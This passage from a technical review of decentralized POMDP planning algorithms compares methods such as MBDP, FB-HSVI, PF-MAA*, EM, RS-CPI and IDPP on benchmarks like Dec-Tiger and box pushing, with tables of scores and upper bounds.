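Point-based incremental pruning, by Dibangoye, Mouaddib and Chaib-draa (2009), searches for the best pair at each chosen belief and abandons a partly built pair once an upper limit on its value falls below the value of the best pair found so far. Point-based policy generation, by Wu, Zilberstein and Chen (2010), builds the best pair directly. The 944,784 pairs in box pushing come from 16 joint actions, each with 243² = 59,049 ways for the two robots to assign the three kept trees to their observations. If the planner fixes robot 2's assignment, it can choose robot 1's tree separately for each observation, which takes 5 × 3 = 15 comparisons. It then fixes robot 1's assignment and improves robot 2's, alternating until neither changes.

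That shortcut can end in a local optimum, and no fast method can avoid this risk in every case. *Point-based backup for decentralized POMDPs* (2010) shows that a single backup for a team is NP-complete, even when the planner considers only one belief and one step. The paper also gives an approximation scheme and an optimal algorithm that scales well in practice.

### A guarantee and what it was worth

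Amato, Carlin and Zilberstein (2007), in *Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, objected that planners such as MBDP can return plans that are "unboundedly below the optimal". Their planner runs exact dynamic programming but also deletes trees that are better than the remaining ones by at most a small amount ε. Each round of these deletions for one agent lowers the team's value by at most ε. With two agents and one round each per step, the plan's value over T steps is within 2Tε of the optimum for any starting distribution.

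A small ε removes too few trees to save enough memory. Amato and colleagues therefore searched for a workable ε, with a limit of ten minutes per step and 2 gigabytes of memory. On Dec-Tiger, the planner could run with useful values of ε only up to about 10 steps. The table shows results for the version that repeats the deletions until nothing changes. Its guarantee is looser than 2Tε, but its scores were mostly better.

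| Steps | Bounded dynamic programming | MBDP | Optimal three-step plan, repeated | Best known later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5.19 | 5.19 | 5.19 | 5.19 (optimal) |
| 4 | −6.7 | 4.80 | 3.19 | 4.80 (optimal) |
| 10 | −98 | 13.21 | 13.57 | 15.18 |
| 50 | −750 | 46.91 | 79.05 | 81.0 |
| 100 | −1,500 | 93.24 | 169.30 | 170.9 |

Bounded dynamic programming scored −1,500 over 100 steps, the same as two agents who open the same door at every step without listening. Listening at every step would have scored −200. The planner could finish only by raising ε until one tree per agent was left. The version with the 2Tε guarantee scored the same, 1,671 points below the best known plan, so its ε must have been at least 8.4. The guarantee held, but at that ε it was too loose to rule out a very poor plan.

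Amato and colleagues attribute MBDP's advantage to its use of the starting state. Their method has to keep trees for every possible starting state, which can be useful if the agents' policies must be ready before the starting state is known. They suggest using their ε test inside MBDP.

The fourth column of the table shows the result of a simple check that the 2007 papers did not make. The agents repeat the optimal three-step plan as often as it fits, forget everything between repetitions, and listen in any steps left over. The plan treats both sides alike, so each repetition has an expected reward of 5.19 wherever the tiger is. MBDP found this three-step plan itself, yet over 100 steps it scored little more than half of what repeating the plan would have scored. Comparing MBDP only with weaker planners did not reveal this shortfall.

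### Merging histories instead of discarding trees

Later planners mostly work forwards from the start. Feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI), by Dibangoye, Amato, Buffet and Charpillet (2016), treats planning as the problem of a central planner who chooses one rule per agent at each step and receives no feedback during the run. The planner's state, called an occupancy state, gives the probability of each combination of a world state and the agents' histories. In Dec-Tiger, after both agents have listened once, it contains eight probabilities, one for each pairing of the two tiger positions with the four combinations of sounds.

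The occupancy state contains everything the planner needs to predict future rewards, and it changes deterministically once the planner has chosen the agents' decision rules. The optimal value is a piecewise-linear convex function of the occupancy state, so the planner can use what it learns about one occupancy state to compute a lower bound on the value of others, as in a single-agent POMDP. FB-HSVI also keeps an upper bound, explores where the two bounds are furthest apart, and stops when the bounds at the initial occupancy state differ by less than a chosen error.

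FB-HSVI merges equivalent histories to keep the occupancy state small. After ten rounds of listening in Dec-Tiger, an agent has 11 groups instead of 1,024 separate histories, which reduces its possible rules from 3^1024 to 3^11 = 177,147. Choosing a pair of rules still takes a lot of computation. FB-HSVI uses integer programming to avoid trying every pair, but the work is exponential in the worst case.

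FB-HSVI, with an allowed error of 0.01, is the standard reference for near-optimal scores, but its guarantee applies only if its upper and lower bounds on the optimal value meet to within that error. On box pushing over 40 steps, its published score is 636, while a newer planner reached 941. If a run stops before the bounds meet, its score is no more guaranteed to be near-optimal than one from MBDP.

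### Searching with optimistic estimates

Multi-agent A* (MAA*) also builds plans from the first step. Szer and Charpillet (2012, first published in 2005) present it as the first complete and optimal heuristic search for finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs. Each node in the search is a joint policy for the first few steps, scored by the reward those steps earn plus an optimistic estimate of the reward from the remaining steps. The planner always extends the node with the highest score. When that node is a complete plan, the plan is optimal, because no plan built from another node can earn more than that node's score.

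The planner searches less when its estimate of future reward is tighter. In three-step Dec-Tiger, opening the right door together on the first step earns −15 on average. If the estimate assumes that the agents will see the state from then on, the remaining two steps are worth 40 and the node scores 25. This is above the optimal value of 5.19, so the planner has to extend the node. If the estimate assumes that the agents will share what they hear without losing reward, the remaining steps are worth 10.8 and the node scores −4.2, so the planner never extends it.

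Extending a node is expensive too. To add a third step in Dec-Tiger, MAA* must choose actions for four histories per agent, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 extensions at once. Recursive small-step MAA* (RS-MAA*), by Koops, Jansen, Junges and Simão (2023), chooses an action for one history at a time, so each node has only three extensions. It also merges equivalent histories, as FB-HSVI does. This clustering is lossless, which means that the best plan for the merged histories is as good as the best plan overall. It cuts the four histories to three per agent, and the eight choices to six. (Al-Husseini and colleagues have extended RS-MAA* to teams that can share histories at some steps.)

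RS-MAA* is exact, but it runs out of time or memory early. It reaches 10 steps on box pushing and only 6 on the 2 × 2 grid. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) gives up exactness to plan for more steps. Its policy-finding version, PF-MAA*, makes three changes.

The first is a sliding window, which makes each agent's action depend only on the step number and the last k observations. After 99 observations in box pushing, an agent has 5^99 possible histories but only 125 possible windows of length three. PF-MAA* also merges windows, though under a stricter condition than for full histories. In Dec-Tiger, the windows "left, right" and "right, left" are equally informative. After the next sound, however, a window of length two drops its oldest entry, so the first keeps "right" and the second keeps "left". Koops and colleagues therefore merge two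 windows only if they also stay equivalent as the agent forgets their oldest entries. They prove that this loses nothing compared with the best plan for unmerged windows of the same length, but they do not bound the loss from using windows instead of full histories.

The second change caps the search. PF-MAA* extends at most L nodes per step of the horizon, with L between 20 and 10,000, and drops nodes that have fallen behind. Without a cap, the search would keep returning to the first few steps, because optimistic estimates favour short, unfinished plans.

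The third is a cruder estimate of future rewards. It comes from planning the next one to three steps carefully and then assuming that, from then on, the team either sees the state or earns the highest possible reward at every step. This is far too optimistic, but it does little harm if it overrates all the nodes equally. The search then effectively looks for plans that do well over the next few steps.

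On box pushing over 100 steps, the best PF-MAA* run scored 2,433.5, and the three high-quality configurations took 401 seconds in total. A genetic algorithm that searches finite-state controllers had reached 2,420.3 in 2013. PF-MAA* did worse on problems where good plans bring rewards late. On the 2 × 2 grid, the best plans start with moves that look bad in the short run, and PF-MAA* scored at most 37.5 over 50 steps, compared with 40.5 for the genetic algorithm. On Mars rovers, the search space was too large, and merging unlikely windows raised the 100-step score from 234 to 244.

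On Dec-Tiger, the fast settings of PF-MAA* scored 169.3 over 100 steps and 79.1 over 50, which match, to one decimal, the scores for repeating the three-step plan. Using windows of three observations raised the scores to 170.9 and 81.0. Koops and colleagues note that windows of four allow better 50-step plans, but PF-MAA* could not find them in the larger search space.

### Ceilings on the best possible score

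Since even nearly optimal plans are NEXP-hard to find, no planner can guarantee finding one quickly for every problem. Seuken and Zilberstein give another reason MBDP lacks a full error bound. A planner for single-agent POMDPs can make its error arbitrarily small by sampling beliefs densely enough. But in a team, an agent's choice depends on what it believes about the others' plans, and a planner that works backwards hasn't yet built the earlier parts of those plans.

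A planner can, however, measure the shortfall on a particular problem if it has an upper bound on the optimal score. The standard way to get one is to solve an easier version of the problem. For example, if the agents could see the state at every step, they would score 2,000 over 100 steps of Dec-Tiger by opening the treasure door every time. This bound is valid but too far above the optimal score to be useful.

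Terminal reward multi-agent A* (TR-MAA*), which Koops and colleagues introduced along with PF-MAA*, computes an upper bound by revealing the state only every few steps. In between, the agents have to act on their own observations. Each new stretch of planning starts from one of a limited number of known states, which keeps the number of beliefs manageable as the horizon grows. To tighten the bound, the method first reveals the agents' joint belief and makes them commit to one more action before it reveals the state. Longer stretches between revelations give a tighter bound but take more computation.

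For box pushing over 100 steps, the upper bound on the optimal score fell from 2,628.1, which assumes the state is always visible, to 2,453.4. The PF-MAA* plan is therefore worth at least 99.2% of the optimum, and improved MBDP's 2007 score of 2,112 was at least 86% of it.

On the other problems, it is less clear how close the best plans are to optimal. For Dec-Tiger over 100 steps, the best plan scores 170.9, which is 83% of the tightest known upper bound of 206.4. The 35.5-point gap could come from poor plans or a loose bound. On the 2 × 2 grid over 50 steps, the best plan scores 86% of the bound. Sinha and colleagues, whose 2026 planner limits the agents' memory, describe PF-MAA*'s results on several problems as very close to optimal. The upper bounds confirm this for box pushing but not for Dec-Tiger or the grid.

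When RS-MAA* can compute an upper bound, it is usually tighter than the one from TR-MAA*. On Mars rovers over 100 steps, RS-MAA* gave a bound of 265.7 and TR-MAA* gave 273.4, so revealing the state even occasionally makes the problem noticeably easier.

### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

FB-HSVI and similar planners choose the rules for all agents together, which takes more computation than any other part of each step. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, choose them one agent after another. The agents still act simultaneously when they carry out the plan. Choosing the rules in sequence doesn't make the plan worse, because maximizing over two rules at once gives the same result as maximizing over one and then the other.

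The gain comes from including agent 1's rule in the planner's state when it chooses agent 2's rule. For each linear piece of the value function, the planner can then choose agent 2's action separately for each of agent 2's histories. After ten rounds of listening in Dec-Tiger, this takes 11 × 3 = 33 comparisons per linear piece, while there are about 3 × 10^10 pairs of rules. Peralez and colleagues prove that the work per choice falls from doubly exponential to polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear pieces. However, the occupancy state can still grow exponentially with the horizon, and the planner now makes one choice per agent at each step.

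The experiments used oSARSA, a learning algorithm that improves one plan over many simulated runs. It sometimes accepts a worse plan to escape a local optimum, and it converges to a near-optimal plan only in the limit. Each run had one hour on a single processor core, and the reported score is the best of three runs. The table compares planners on 100-step problems.

| | Dec-Tiger | Box pushing | Mars rovers |
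| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBDP or improved MBDP (2007) | 93.2 | 2,112.1 | not reported |
| FB-HSVI (2016) | 170.9 | not reported | 249.9 |
| PF-MAA* (2024) | 170.9 | 2,433.5 | 234.1 |
| oSARSA, one rule at a time (2024) | 170.9 | 2,366.2 | 255.2 |
| Best known ceiling | 206.4 | 2,453.4 | 265.7 |

No planner leads on every problem. Peralez and colleagues did not compare their method with PF-MAA*, which had scored better on box pushing a few months earlier. On Mars rovers, their plan's value is at least 96% of the optimum. Choosing rules in sequence clearly helped, since the same algorithm scored 1,895 on box pushing and ran out of time on Mars rovers when it chose rules jointly.

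The sequential method matters most for larger teams, where the joint choice quickly becomes impossible. With seven recycling robots, the joint version couldn't finish a two-step plan within the hour, while the sequential version planned ten steps. Karabulut and Braun also use their counts of policy trees in exact dynamic programming for teams of interchangeable agents. With twelve agents and three trees, the planner evaluates one agent's tree against 78 counts instead of 177,147 combinations of the others' trees. With 27 trees, there are about 855 million counts.

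There are no published upper bounds for the larger teams, which would help show how far a planner's score is from the best possible. For Dec-Tiger with five agents, the sequential planner scored 3.84 over four steps and −5.43 over eight. If the five-agent game treats the two doors alike, as the two-agent game does, the team can play the four-step plan, forget everything, and then play either the same plan or its mirror image, with the doors swapped. At least one of these is worth 3.84 or more whatever the odds of the tiger's position by then, so an eight-step plan worth at least 7.68 exists. The planner fell more than 13 points short of that, though it scored well above the two learning methods in the same table, which scored −14.97 and −128.98.

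## Experiments with agents that have a fixed number of memory states

The planners in the previous section limit their own storage, while other methods fix the size of each agent's finite-state controller and search for the best controllers of that size. Most of the early experiments use infinite-horizon tasks with a discount factor of 0.9, so their scores are much smaller than the 100-step totals above.

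### The value of a pair of controllers

Suppose agent 1's controller is in node p, agent 2's is in node q, and the world is in state s. The expected total reward from that point on is

V(p, q, s) = Σ Pr(a | p) · Pr(b | q) · [R(s, a, b) + γ Σ Pr(s′, o₁, o₂ | s, a, b) · Pr(p′ | p, o₁) · Pr(q′ | q, o₂) · V(p′, q′, s′)]

The outer sum runs over the agents' actions a and b, and the inner sum over the next state, the two observations and the two next nodes. Some papers also let the next node depend on the agent's own action.

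If two one-node controllers in Dec-Tiger both open the left door at every step, the tiger is placed behind a random door each time, so the expected future value is always the same. The equation gives V = −50 + 0.9 × (−150) = −185 if the tiger is on the left and 20 + 0.9 × (−150) = −115 if it is on the right. The average is −150, compared with −20 for listening forever.

For fixed controllers, these equations are linear. If the planner also chooses the probabilities, the equations multiply unknown probabilities by each other and by unknown values, and the problem can have many local optima. One local optimum is the pair of controllers that always open the left door. The team averages −15 per step, but it would average −46 if one agent listened instead and −100 if one agent opened the other door. Extra memory doesn't help an agent whose partner behaves this way, because the sounds it hears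 carry no information. Four of the methods described below (bounded policy iteration, nonlinear programming, expectation maximization and best response) stay at this pair if they start there.

### Three ways to improve controllers of a fixed size

Bounded policy iteration for Dec-POMDPs (DEC-BPI), which Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein published in 2005, changes one node of one agent's controller at a time. It uses a linear program to search for better action and transition probabilities for that node, assuming that the old controllers take over from the next step. The program is linear because the old controllers' values are already known. DEC-BPI accepts a change only if the value rises in every world state and for every node the other agent might be in.

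That condition is very strict. Suppose neither node in the broadcast channel ever sends, so every state has value 0. Letting node 1 send would earn a reward whenever its buffer is full and lose nothing otherwise. But it would gain nothing in states where the buffer is empty, so the linear program finds no change that improves every state, and the nodes never start sending. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* describes the same problem for a single agent. The method stops once each controller node's value matches that of a full backup at even one belief, however much the backup would gain at other beliefs.

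Amato and colleagues instead wrote the problem as one nonlinear program. Its variables are the action probabilities, the transition probabilities and the values V. The program maximizes the value of the starting nodes at the starting distribution. The value equation is a constraint, and other constraints prevent an agent's choices from depending on its partner's node or observations. This optimizes all the controllers together and does not account for situations that the starting distribution rules out. An exact solution would give the best controllers of that size, but available solvers guarantee only a local optimum.

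The program also grows quickly. For the broadcast channel with five observations, it has 108 variables with one node per agent and 25,728 with four. The average solving time rose from 1 second to 4,061 seconds, but the score was 9.1 at every size. The plan in which only node 1 sends also scores 9.1, and it needs no memory.

Kumar and Zilberstein (2012), in *Anytime Planning for Decentralized POMDPs using Expectation Maximization*, turn planning into a statistical estimation problem. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each one as a probability of success. To reproduce the discounting, they draw a random stopping time T with probability γ^T (1 − γ). The controllers most likely to succeed at time T are then the ones with the highest value.

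Expectation maximization (EM) raises the team's chance of success over repeated rounds. In each round, a forward pass computes how often the team visits each combination of nodes and state, and a backward pass computes how much success follows from each combination. EM then multiplies each action's probability by a weight that reflects the success that follows the action, and rescales the results to add up to one. It updates the node transitions in the same way. Because the update multiplies the old probabilities, an action with probability zero stays at zero, however good it is. No round makes the controllers worse, so a user can stop at any time.

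The rescaling also makes substantial differences in value look negligible. In Dec-Tiger, it maps the penalty of −101 to 0 and the reward of 20 to 1, so listening together counts as 0.82. EM stopped at a success probability of 0.813, and the best controllers from the nonlinear program corresponded to 0.827. On the original scale, these two results are worth −19 and −3.

The table gives the scores Kumar and Zilberstein report, averaged over ten random starts. For the broadcast channel, the range covers controllers of one to four nodes.

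| | DEC-BPI | Nonlinear program | EM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcast channel | 4.1 to 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.05 |
| Dec-Tiger | −77 | −3 | −19 |
| Meeting on a grid | 0 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Recycling robots | 55 | 51 | 62 |
| Mars rovers | −1.2 | 8.1 | 9.9 |

The rewards described earlier cap the total at 50, so the recycling robots scores must come from a version of the problem with higher rewards. DEC-BPI did worst on all the other problems. On the broadcast channel, its average fell from 4.7 to 4.1 when the controllers grew from one node to two, although the best two-node controllers can't be worse than the best one-node controllers. On Dec-Tiger, Amato and colleagues could not get its average above −50 with controllers of any size up to 22 nodes.

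The Dec-Tiger scores are poor compared with a handwritten plan. Agents that repeat the optimal three-step plan forever earn about 13.4 with γ = 0.9, while EM scores −19, barely better than listening forever. The repeated plan takes six nodes per agent (one for the first listen, two to record the first sound and three for the last action).

Amato and Zilberstein, in *What's Worth Memorizing*, argue that part of the difficulty comes from searching over nodes that have no meaning. They decide in advance what the memory records and search only for the action to take in each memory state. For Dec-Tiger, the memory is a counter from −2 to 2 that moves one way after the observation "left" and the other way after "right", and returns to 0 when the agent opens a door. Each agent then has 3^5 = 243 possible policies, compared with about 2.4 billion deterministic five-node controllers. A branch-and-bound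 search can find the best actions for such a memory, discarding partial policies whose optimistic value estimates are too low.

The method depends on someone knowing what is worth remembering. In Dec-Tiger, the counter can also be out of date, because the tiger moves when the partner opens a door, but the agent's counter still holds the evidence from before the move.

### Best responses with controllers

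Nair and colleagues introduced the method of fixing all agents' policies but one and solving the remaining agent's problem, using policy trees. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to infinite-horizon tasks by giving every agent a finite-state controller. The agent being optimized then faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the world state, the other agents' current nodes and its own latest observation. In Dec-Tiger with a three-node partner, this gives 2 world states × 3 nodes × 2 observations = 12 hidden states, however long the task runs. With policy trees, the partner would have about a million possible observation histories after 20 steps.

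The Inf-JESP algorithm solves this POMDP with a standard single-agent solver and turns the solution into a controller. It keeps the new controller only if the team's value rises, then moves on to the next agent. It stops when a full round brings no improvement. There are finitely many deterministic controllers of a given size and each accepted one improves the team's value, so with an exact solver the search must end at a local optimum, called a Nash equilibrium in game theory. As the number of random restarts grows, the probability of finding the best controllers of that size approaches 1.

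In practice, Inf-JESP doesn't enforce a limit on the number of controller nodes. The solver's time limit keeps the controllers small, so its scores don't show what a given number of nodes can achieve. The group's next paper, *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (2023), introduces MC-JESP, which replaces the exact model with simulations and builds the controller node by node. Both methods avoid DEC-BPI's strict condition because they change a whole controller at once and evaluate it only from the actual starting point. If both agents always open the left door, neither method can improve on that pair of controllers, because opening the left door is the best response to a partner that does so.

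### Optimism as a way out of poor local optima

In April 2026, Sinha and colleagues published risk-seeking conservative policy iteration (RS-CPI), which keeps the number of memory states fixed and is designed to avoid poor local optima. Each agent has a separate rule for each time step, which uses its latest observation and previous agent state. With two agent states, a Dec-Tiger agent has four possible combinations of observation and agent state at each step. For each one, it chooses among six combinations of an action and a next agent state.

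Sinha and colleagues explain the main idea with a game that lasts one step. The team receives these rewards:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 plays a | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −10 | 6 |

Both agents start by playing *a* with probability 0.9. Agent 1 expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from *a* and −0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = −8.4 from *b*, so it switches to always playing *a*. Agent 2 then does the same, and the team stays at a payoff of 2. Ordinary best response reaches the payoff of 6 only if the first agent to choose has a partner that plays *a* less than 57% of the time.

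RS-CPI replaces the expected reward E[X] with

(1/λ) · log E[e^(λX)]

For λ above 0, this average gives extra weight to high rewards, and as λ shrinks to 0 it becomes the ordinary expectation. With λ = 1, agent 1 values a at about 1.9 and b at about 3.7, so it switches to b, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6. With λ = 0.5, agent 1 would still choose a, because it prefers b only when λ exceeds about 0.55. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would lower this threshold to about 0.055, so a value of λ that works on one problem may not work on another.

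Optimism can't help if agent 2 plays a with certainty, because b is then sure to earn −10. Best responses produce exactly such certainties, since an agent's best choice is normally a single action. RS-CPI therefore moves each rule only part of the way towards the best response:

new rule = (1 − α) · old rule + α · best response

When α is below 1, an action that the policy once used keeps some probability, so the teammates can still discover that matching it would help.

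1. Compute the probability of each combination of world state, observations and agent states at every step under the current policies.
2. Start from the last step and work backwards, computing the risk-seeking value of each choice.
3. For each situation an agent can be in, average over everything the agent doesn't know and find its best action and next agent state.
4. Move the agent's rule part of the way towards that choice.

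The algorithm starts with a positive λ, lowers it steadily to 0 and then continues with ordinary expected reward until the policies converge. For any fixed λ, no update lowers the risk-seeking value, but expected reward is guaranteed not to fall only after λ reaches 0. A drawback of the formula is that it treats uncertainty about the partner and uncertainty about the world the same way, even though the partner can learn to play b and optimism can't change where the tiger is.

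RS-CPI stops when no agent can gain by changing its rule at a single step, which is a weaker guarantee than a best response. To start using memory, an agent must change its rules at two steps, one to store a sound and a later one to act on it, and neither change helps without the other. In Dec-Tiger, RS-CPI therefore cannot improve two agents that always listen and never store anything, although an agent that stored its first sound could open a door alone after two matching sounds, for an average of 5.7.

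### What RS-CPI scored

Sinha and colleagues tested teams of two agents on four standard problems. They tuned α and the starting λ separately for each problem, ran the algorithm from five random starts and reported the best result. The scores of the competing planners come from earlier papers. The table shows the total undiscounted reward over 100 steps.

| Agent states | Dec-Tiger | Box pushing | Mars rovers |
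| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −123.01 | 2,228.57 | 252.63 |
| 2 | 120.30 | 2,352.18 | 251.95 |
| 3 | 145.14 | 2,410.70 | 253.93 |
| 4 | 152.04 | 2,421.33 | not run |
| Best planner that uses histories | 170.9 | 2,433.5 | 255.2 |
| Best known ceiling | 206.4 | 2,453.4 | 265.7 |

(The paper's comparison with other planners gives 252.63 as the two-state score on Mars rovers. This is the one-state score, and the same mistake affects the shorter horizons.)

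On the fourth problem, recycling robots, RS-CPI with two agent states matched the best known score of 308.79. With the same number of states, it also matched the best known Dec-Tiger scores for 6 and 9 steps, 10.38 and 15.57. These are the scores for playing the optimal three-step plan two and three times in a row.

That match shows that two agent states can carry out the repeated plan. At the second step, the agent stores its first sound. At the third, it hears the second sound, compares it with the stored one and opens a door if they agree. It then starts again, using its clock to time the restart. Over 100 steps this policy earns 169.30, 49 points more than the policy RS-CPI found with two states and 17 more than the one it found with four.

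The Dec-Tiger column is therefore weak evidence of how much each extra state helps. Adding a second state helps a great deal, since remembering a single sound brings the team within 2 points of the best known plan. The later gain from 120 to 152 must come from easier searching, because two states already allow nearly all the reward. The abstract's claim of near-optimal performance holds for Dec-Tiger at some short horizons but not at 100 steps.

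RS-CPI's score sometimes fell when agents had more memory, even though a larger memory can't lower the best possible score. On Dec-Tiger over 50 steps, it fell from 71.64 with three memory states to 69.71 with four. On Mars rovers over 20 steps, it fell from 52.36 with two states to 50.59 with three.

Sinha and colleagues also removed the two new ingredients in turn, keeping two agent states and 100 steps.

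| | Dec-Tiger | Box pushing | Mars rovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −200.00 | 753.44 | 178.40 |
| Optimism only | −200.00 | 597.68 | 249.29 |
| Partial updates only | 91.93 | 771.35 | 178.60 |
| Both | 120.30 | 2,352.18 | 252.63 |

A score of −200 in Dec-Tiger means that the agents listened at every step, which is consistent with their being stuck in a policy where no agent stores anything in memory. Combining the two ingredients matters most in box pushing, where each one alone either doesn't help or makes the results worse. On Mars rovers, optimism accounts for almost all of the improvement. However, the reduced versions ran with settings tuned for the full algorithm, and they might have done better with their own.

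### How much memory the large benchmarks need

Agents with one memory state, which follow reactive policies, do surprisingly well on the larger problems. Sinha and colleagues conclude that box pushing and Mars rovers are easier than their size suggests, and they call for benchmarks that require memory as well as large spaces.

Their box-pushing policy shows why memory matters so little in this problem. At the start, both robots see an empty square and move forward. Each then sees the other robot and turns towards the large box. Once both see the large box, they push it, and the problem resets. A robot doesn't need to remember that it has moved or turned, because it can infer this from what it sees. If one robot's first move fails, it uses the clock and its latest observation to decide to turn around and push a small box instead, which also resets the problem.

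For Mars rovers, no plan can score more than 265.7, so memory can add at most about 13 points to the reactive policy's 252.63, regardless of how well RS-CPI searches. The reactive policy also scores higher than FB-HSVI (249.9) and PF-MAA* (234.1), which both let agents use longer histories.

The case is weaker for box pushing. PF-MAA* scores 205 points more than the reactive policy's 2,228.57, about the value of two extra deliveries of the large box. Some of that gap may be due to a poor search, since nobody has shown that 2,228.57 is the best reactive score. Still, the reactive policy scores at least 91% of the optimum and exceeds the 2,112 that improved MBDP scored in 2007.

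These results also depend on the agents knowing the current time step. The policy can assign different actions to the same observation at different steps, and a robot that repeats a cycle can use the time to work out which stage it has reached. Over 100 steps, a "one-state" Mars rover follows a table of 800 entries. The scores therefore don't show how well an agent with one memory state and no clock would do.

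### A solver for problems without randomness

Best-response methods have made the most progress on problems with no randomness after the start. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* defines a class of Dec-POMDPs in which the state and the joint action fully determine the next state and every agent's observation, so the agents are uncertain only about the starting state. For example, a robot with error-free sensors faces this kind of problem when it must find out which doors are locked.

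Planning for such a team is still hard, because different starting states lead to different histories and each agent must allow for everything the others may have seen. But if the other agents follow fixed deterministic controllers, the remaining agent's problem is a deterministic POMDP. That agent can then easily track its belief by listing the possible starting states and removing those that its observations contradict.

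The solver, Iterative Deterministic POMDP Planning (IDPP), follows the same loop as Inf-JESP but solves these single-agent problems with a specialized algorithm. It also starts from better controllers than random ones. To compute them, each agent plans under the false assumption that its teammates can see the whole state and follow the best plan for that case.

The paper introduces two test problems. In one, two agents travel to their own goals on a grid where some connections may be blocked. An agent discovers a blockage only when it reaches one end of the connection. Each arrival earns a reward of 500, and each move subtracts the distance traveled. The agents can't send messages, but they see each other's positions, so each can infer from the other's path which connections are probably open. In the other problem, two agents collect boxes from unknown positions and earn 100 for each delivery.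 Each sees only the 3 × 3 area around itself.

The next table gives average discounted rewards over ten runs, with planning times in brackets. Each run had a limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Problem | States | Inf-JESP | MC-JESP | IDPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel, 3 × 3 grid, 5 uncertain connections | 2,600 | 918 (24 s) | 874 (159 s) | 913 (2 s) |
| Travel, 5 × 5 grid, 14 uncertain connections | over 10 million | out of memory | 531 (69 min) | 873 (28 min) |
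| Collecting 2 boxes, 4 × 3 grid | 4,700 | 186 (45 s) | 178 (384 s) | 184 (2 s) |
| Collecting 4 boxes, 5 × 5 grid | 2.8 million | out of memory | 237 (142 min) | 316 (78 min) |

The larger travel problem has 16,384 possible starting states and about 1,800 observations per agent, compared with eight observations in the Mars rovers problem. An implementation of the exact search method MAA* ran out of memory within about a minute on the smallest travel problem, even for a ten-step plan. Two learning methods scored 456 and 253 on the largest travel problem after 10,000 practice runs each.

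Most of IDPP's advantage on large problems comes from the best-response rounds. On the largest travel problem, the starting controllers earned 517, and a few rounds raised this to 873. On the two smallest problems, Inf-JESP scored slightly higher than IDPP, so IDPP doesn't always find the best controllers. No one has computed upper bounds for the larger problems, so the scores of 873 and 316 could be well below the optimum.

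The deterministic assumption rules out most of the standard benchmarks. In Dec-Tiger, each agent hears the wrong sound 15% of the time, and the robots in box pushing sometimes fail to move. IDPP also lets the solver decide how many nodes each controller gets, and the published scores don't include controller sizes. The scores therefore show how large a problem a planner can handle when each agent runs a controller, but not how much a memory limit lowers the team's reward.

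## Experiments with plans that include communication

Inf-JESP and IDPP build on joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP), Nair and colleagues' 2003 best-response method for policy trees. One version of JESP finds each best response by trying every tree, while the other uses dynamic programming over the agent's belief about the world and its partner's history. For three steps of Dec-Tiger on a 2003 desktop computer, trying every tree took 318 seconds and dynamic programming took less than a millisecond.

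The faster version still slows down quickly as the horizon grows, taking 1.4 seconds for six steps and 30 seconds for seven. By the paper's complexity formula, each extra step multiplies the work by about 12, because the agent chooses among three actions and two sounds, and its partner can make two sounds. At that rate, ten steps would take more than 14 hours.

JESP can also stop at a poor plan. In the second reward table of the 2003 paper, agents are never penalized for opening the right-hand door together, so two agents that always do so earn 20 over two steps. JESP sometimes settled on listening twice, for −4, because an agent whose partner listens loses 46 points on average by opening a door. JESP found the better plan when restarted from other random policies.

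### How synchronization shortens the plan

*Communication for Improving Policy Computation in Distributed POMDPs* (2004), by Nair, Roth, Yokoo and Tambe, adds communication to JESP. Agents can synchronize by exchanging everything they have done and observed since the last exchange. The resulting joint belief contains all the past information that is useful for choosing actions, so each agent can start a new policy tree, and the planner no longer has to track what the partner might have observed before the exchange.

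The exchange saves space only if the plan is written in a suitable form. Treating a partner's messages as extra observations makes an agent's history longer. The 2004 paper instead uses a compact form, in which an agent's choice depends on the joint belief at the last synchronization and its own observations since then. The paper reports that this form saves space and time, and that never letting agents go more than K steps without communicating saves more of both.

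Take 12 steps of Dec-Tiger, with an exchange after every third step. Each small tree covers three steps and has seven nodes.

| One agent's plan | Trees | Nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No communication | 1 | 4,095 |
| An exchange every 3 steps, one tree for each possible joint record of sounds | 266,305 | 1,864,135 |
| An exchange every 3 steps, one tree for each possible joint belief | 40 | 280 |

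The last row is so small because the joint belief in Dec-Tiger depends only on how many more left sounds than right sounds the team has heard since a door last opened. Two agents hear six sounds in three steps, so this difference can take seven values at the first exchange, 13 at the second and 19 at the third. In a problem where almost every record leads to a different belief, the number of trees would grow exponentially again, and K would limit only the depth of each tree.

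The rule need not reduce the team's reward much. In three-step Dec-Tiger, a team that exchanges sounds once, after the second listen, earns 13.0, the same as a team that shares every sound immediately. A silent team earns 5.2, so the single exchange is worth up to 7.8 points. But a fixed schedule also forces exchanges that change nothing. For example, just after both agents have opened a door, their joint belief is 50–50 and the sounds they hear are uninformative.

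### Sensor teams that talk on a schedule

*Introducing Communication in Dis-POMDPs with Locality of Interaction* (Tasaki, Yabu and colleagues, 2010) extended two planners and applied scheduled synchronization to the sensor network problem, in which each sensor shares rewards only with its neighbours.

- LID-JESP is a version of JESP for networks. Each sensor computes how much its best response would gain, and the one with the largest gain among its neighbours changes its policy.
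- SPIDER arranges the sensors in a tree and searches it with upper bounds on the value of unfinished plans. It finds the best joint policy.

Without messages, SPIDER could plan for about four steps and LID-JESP for about six.

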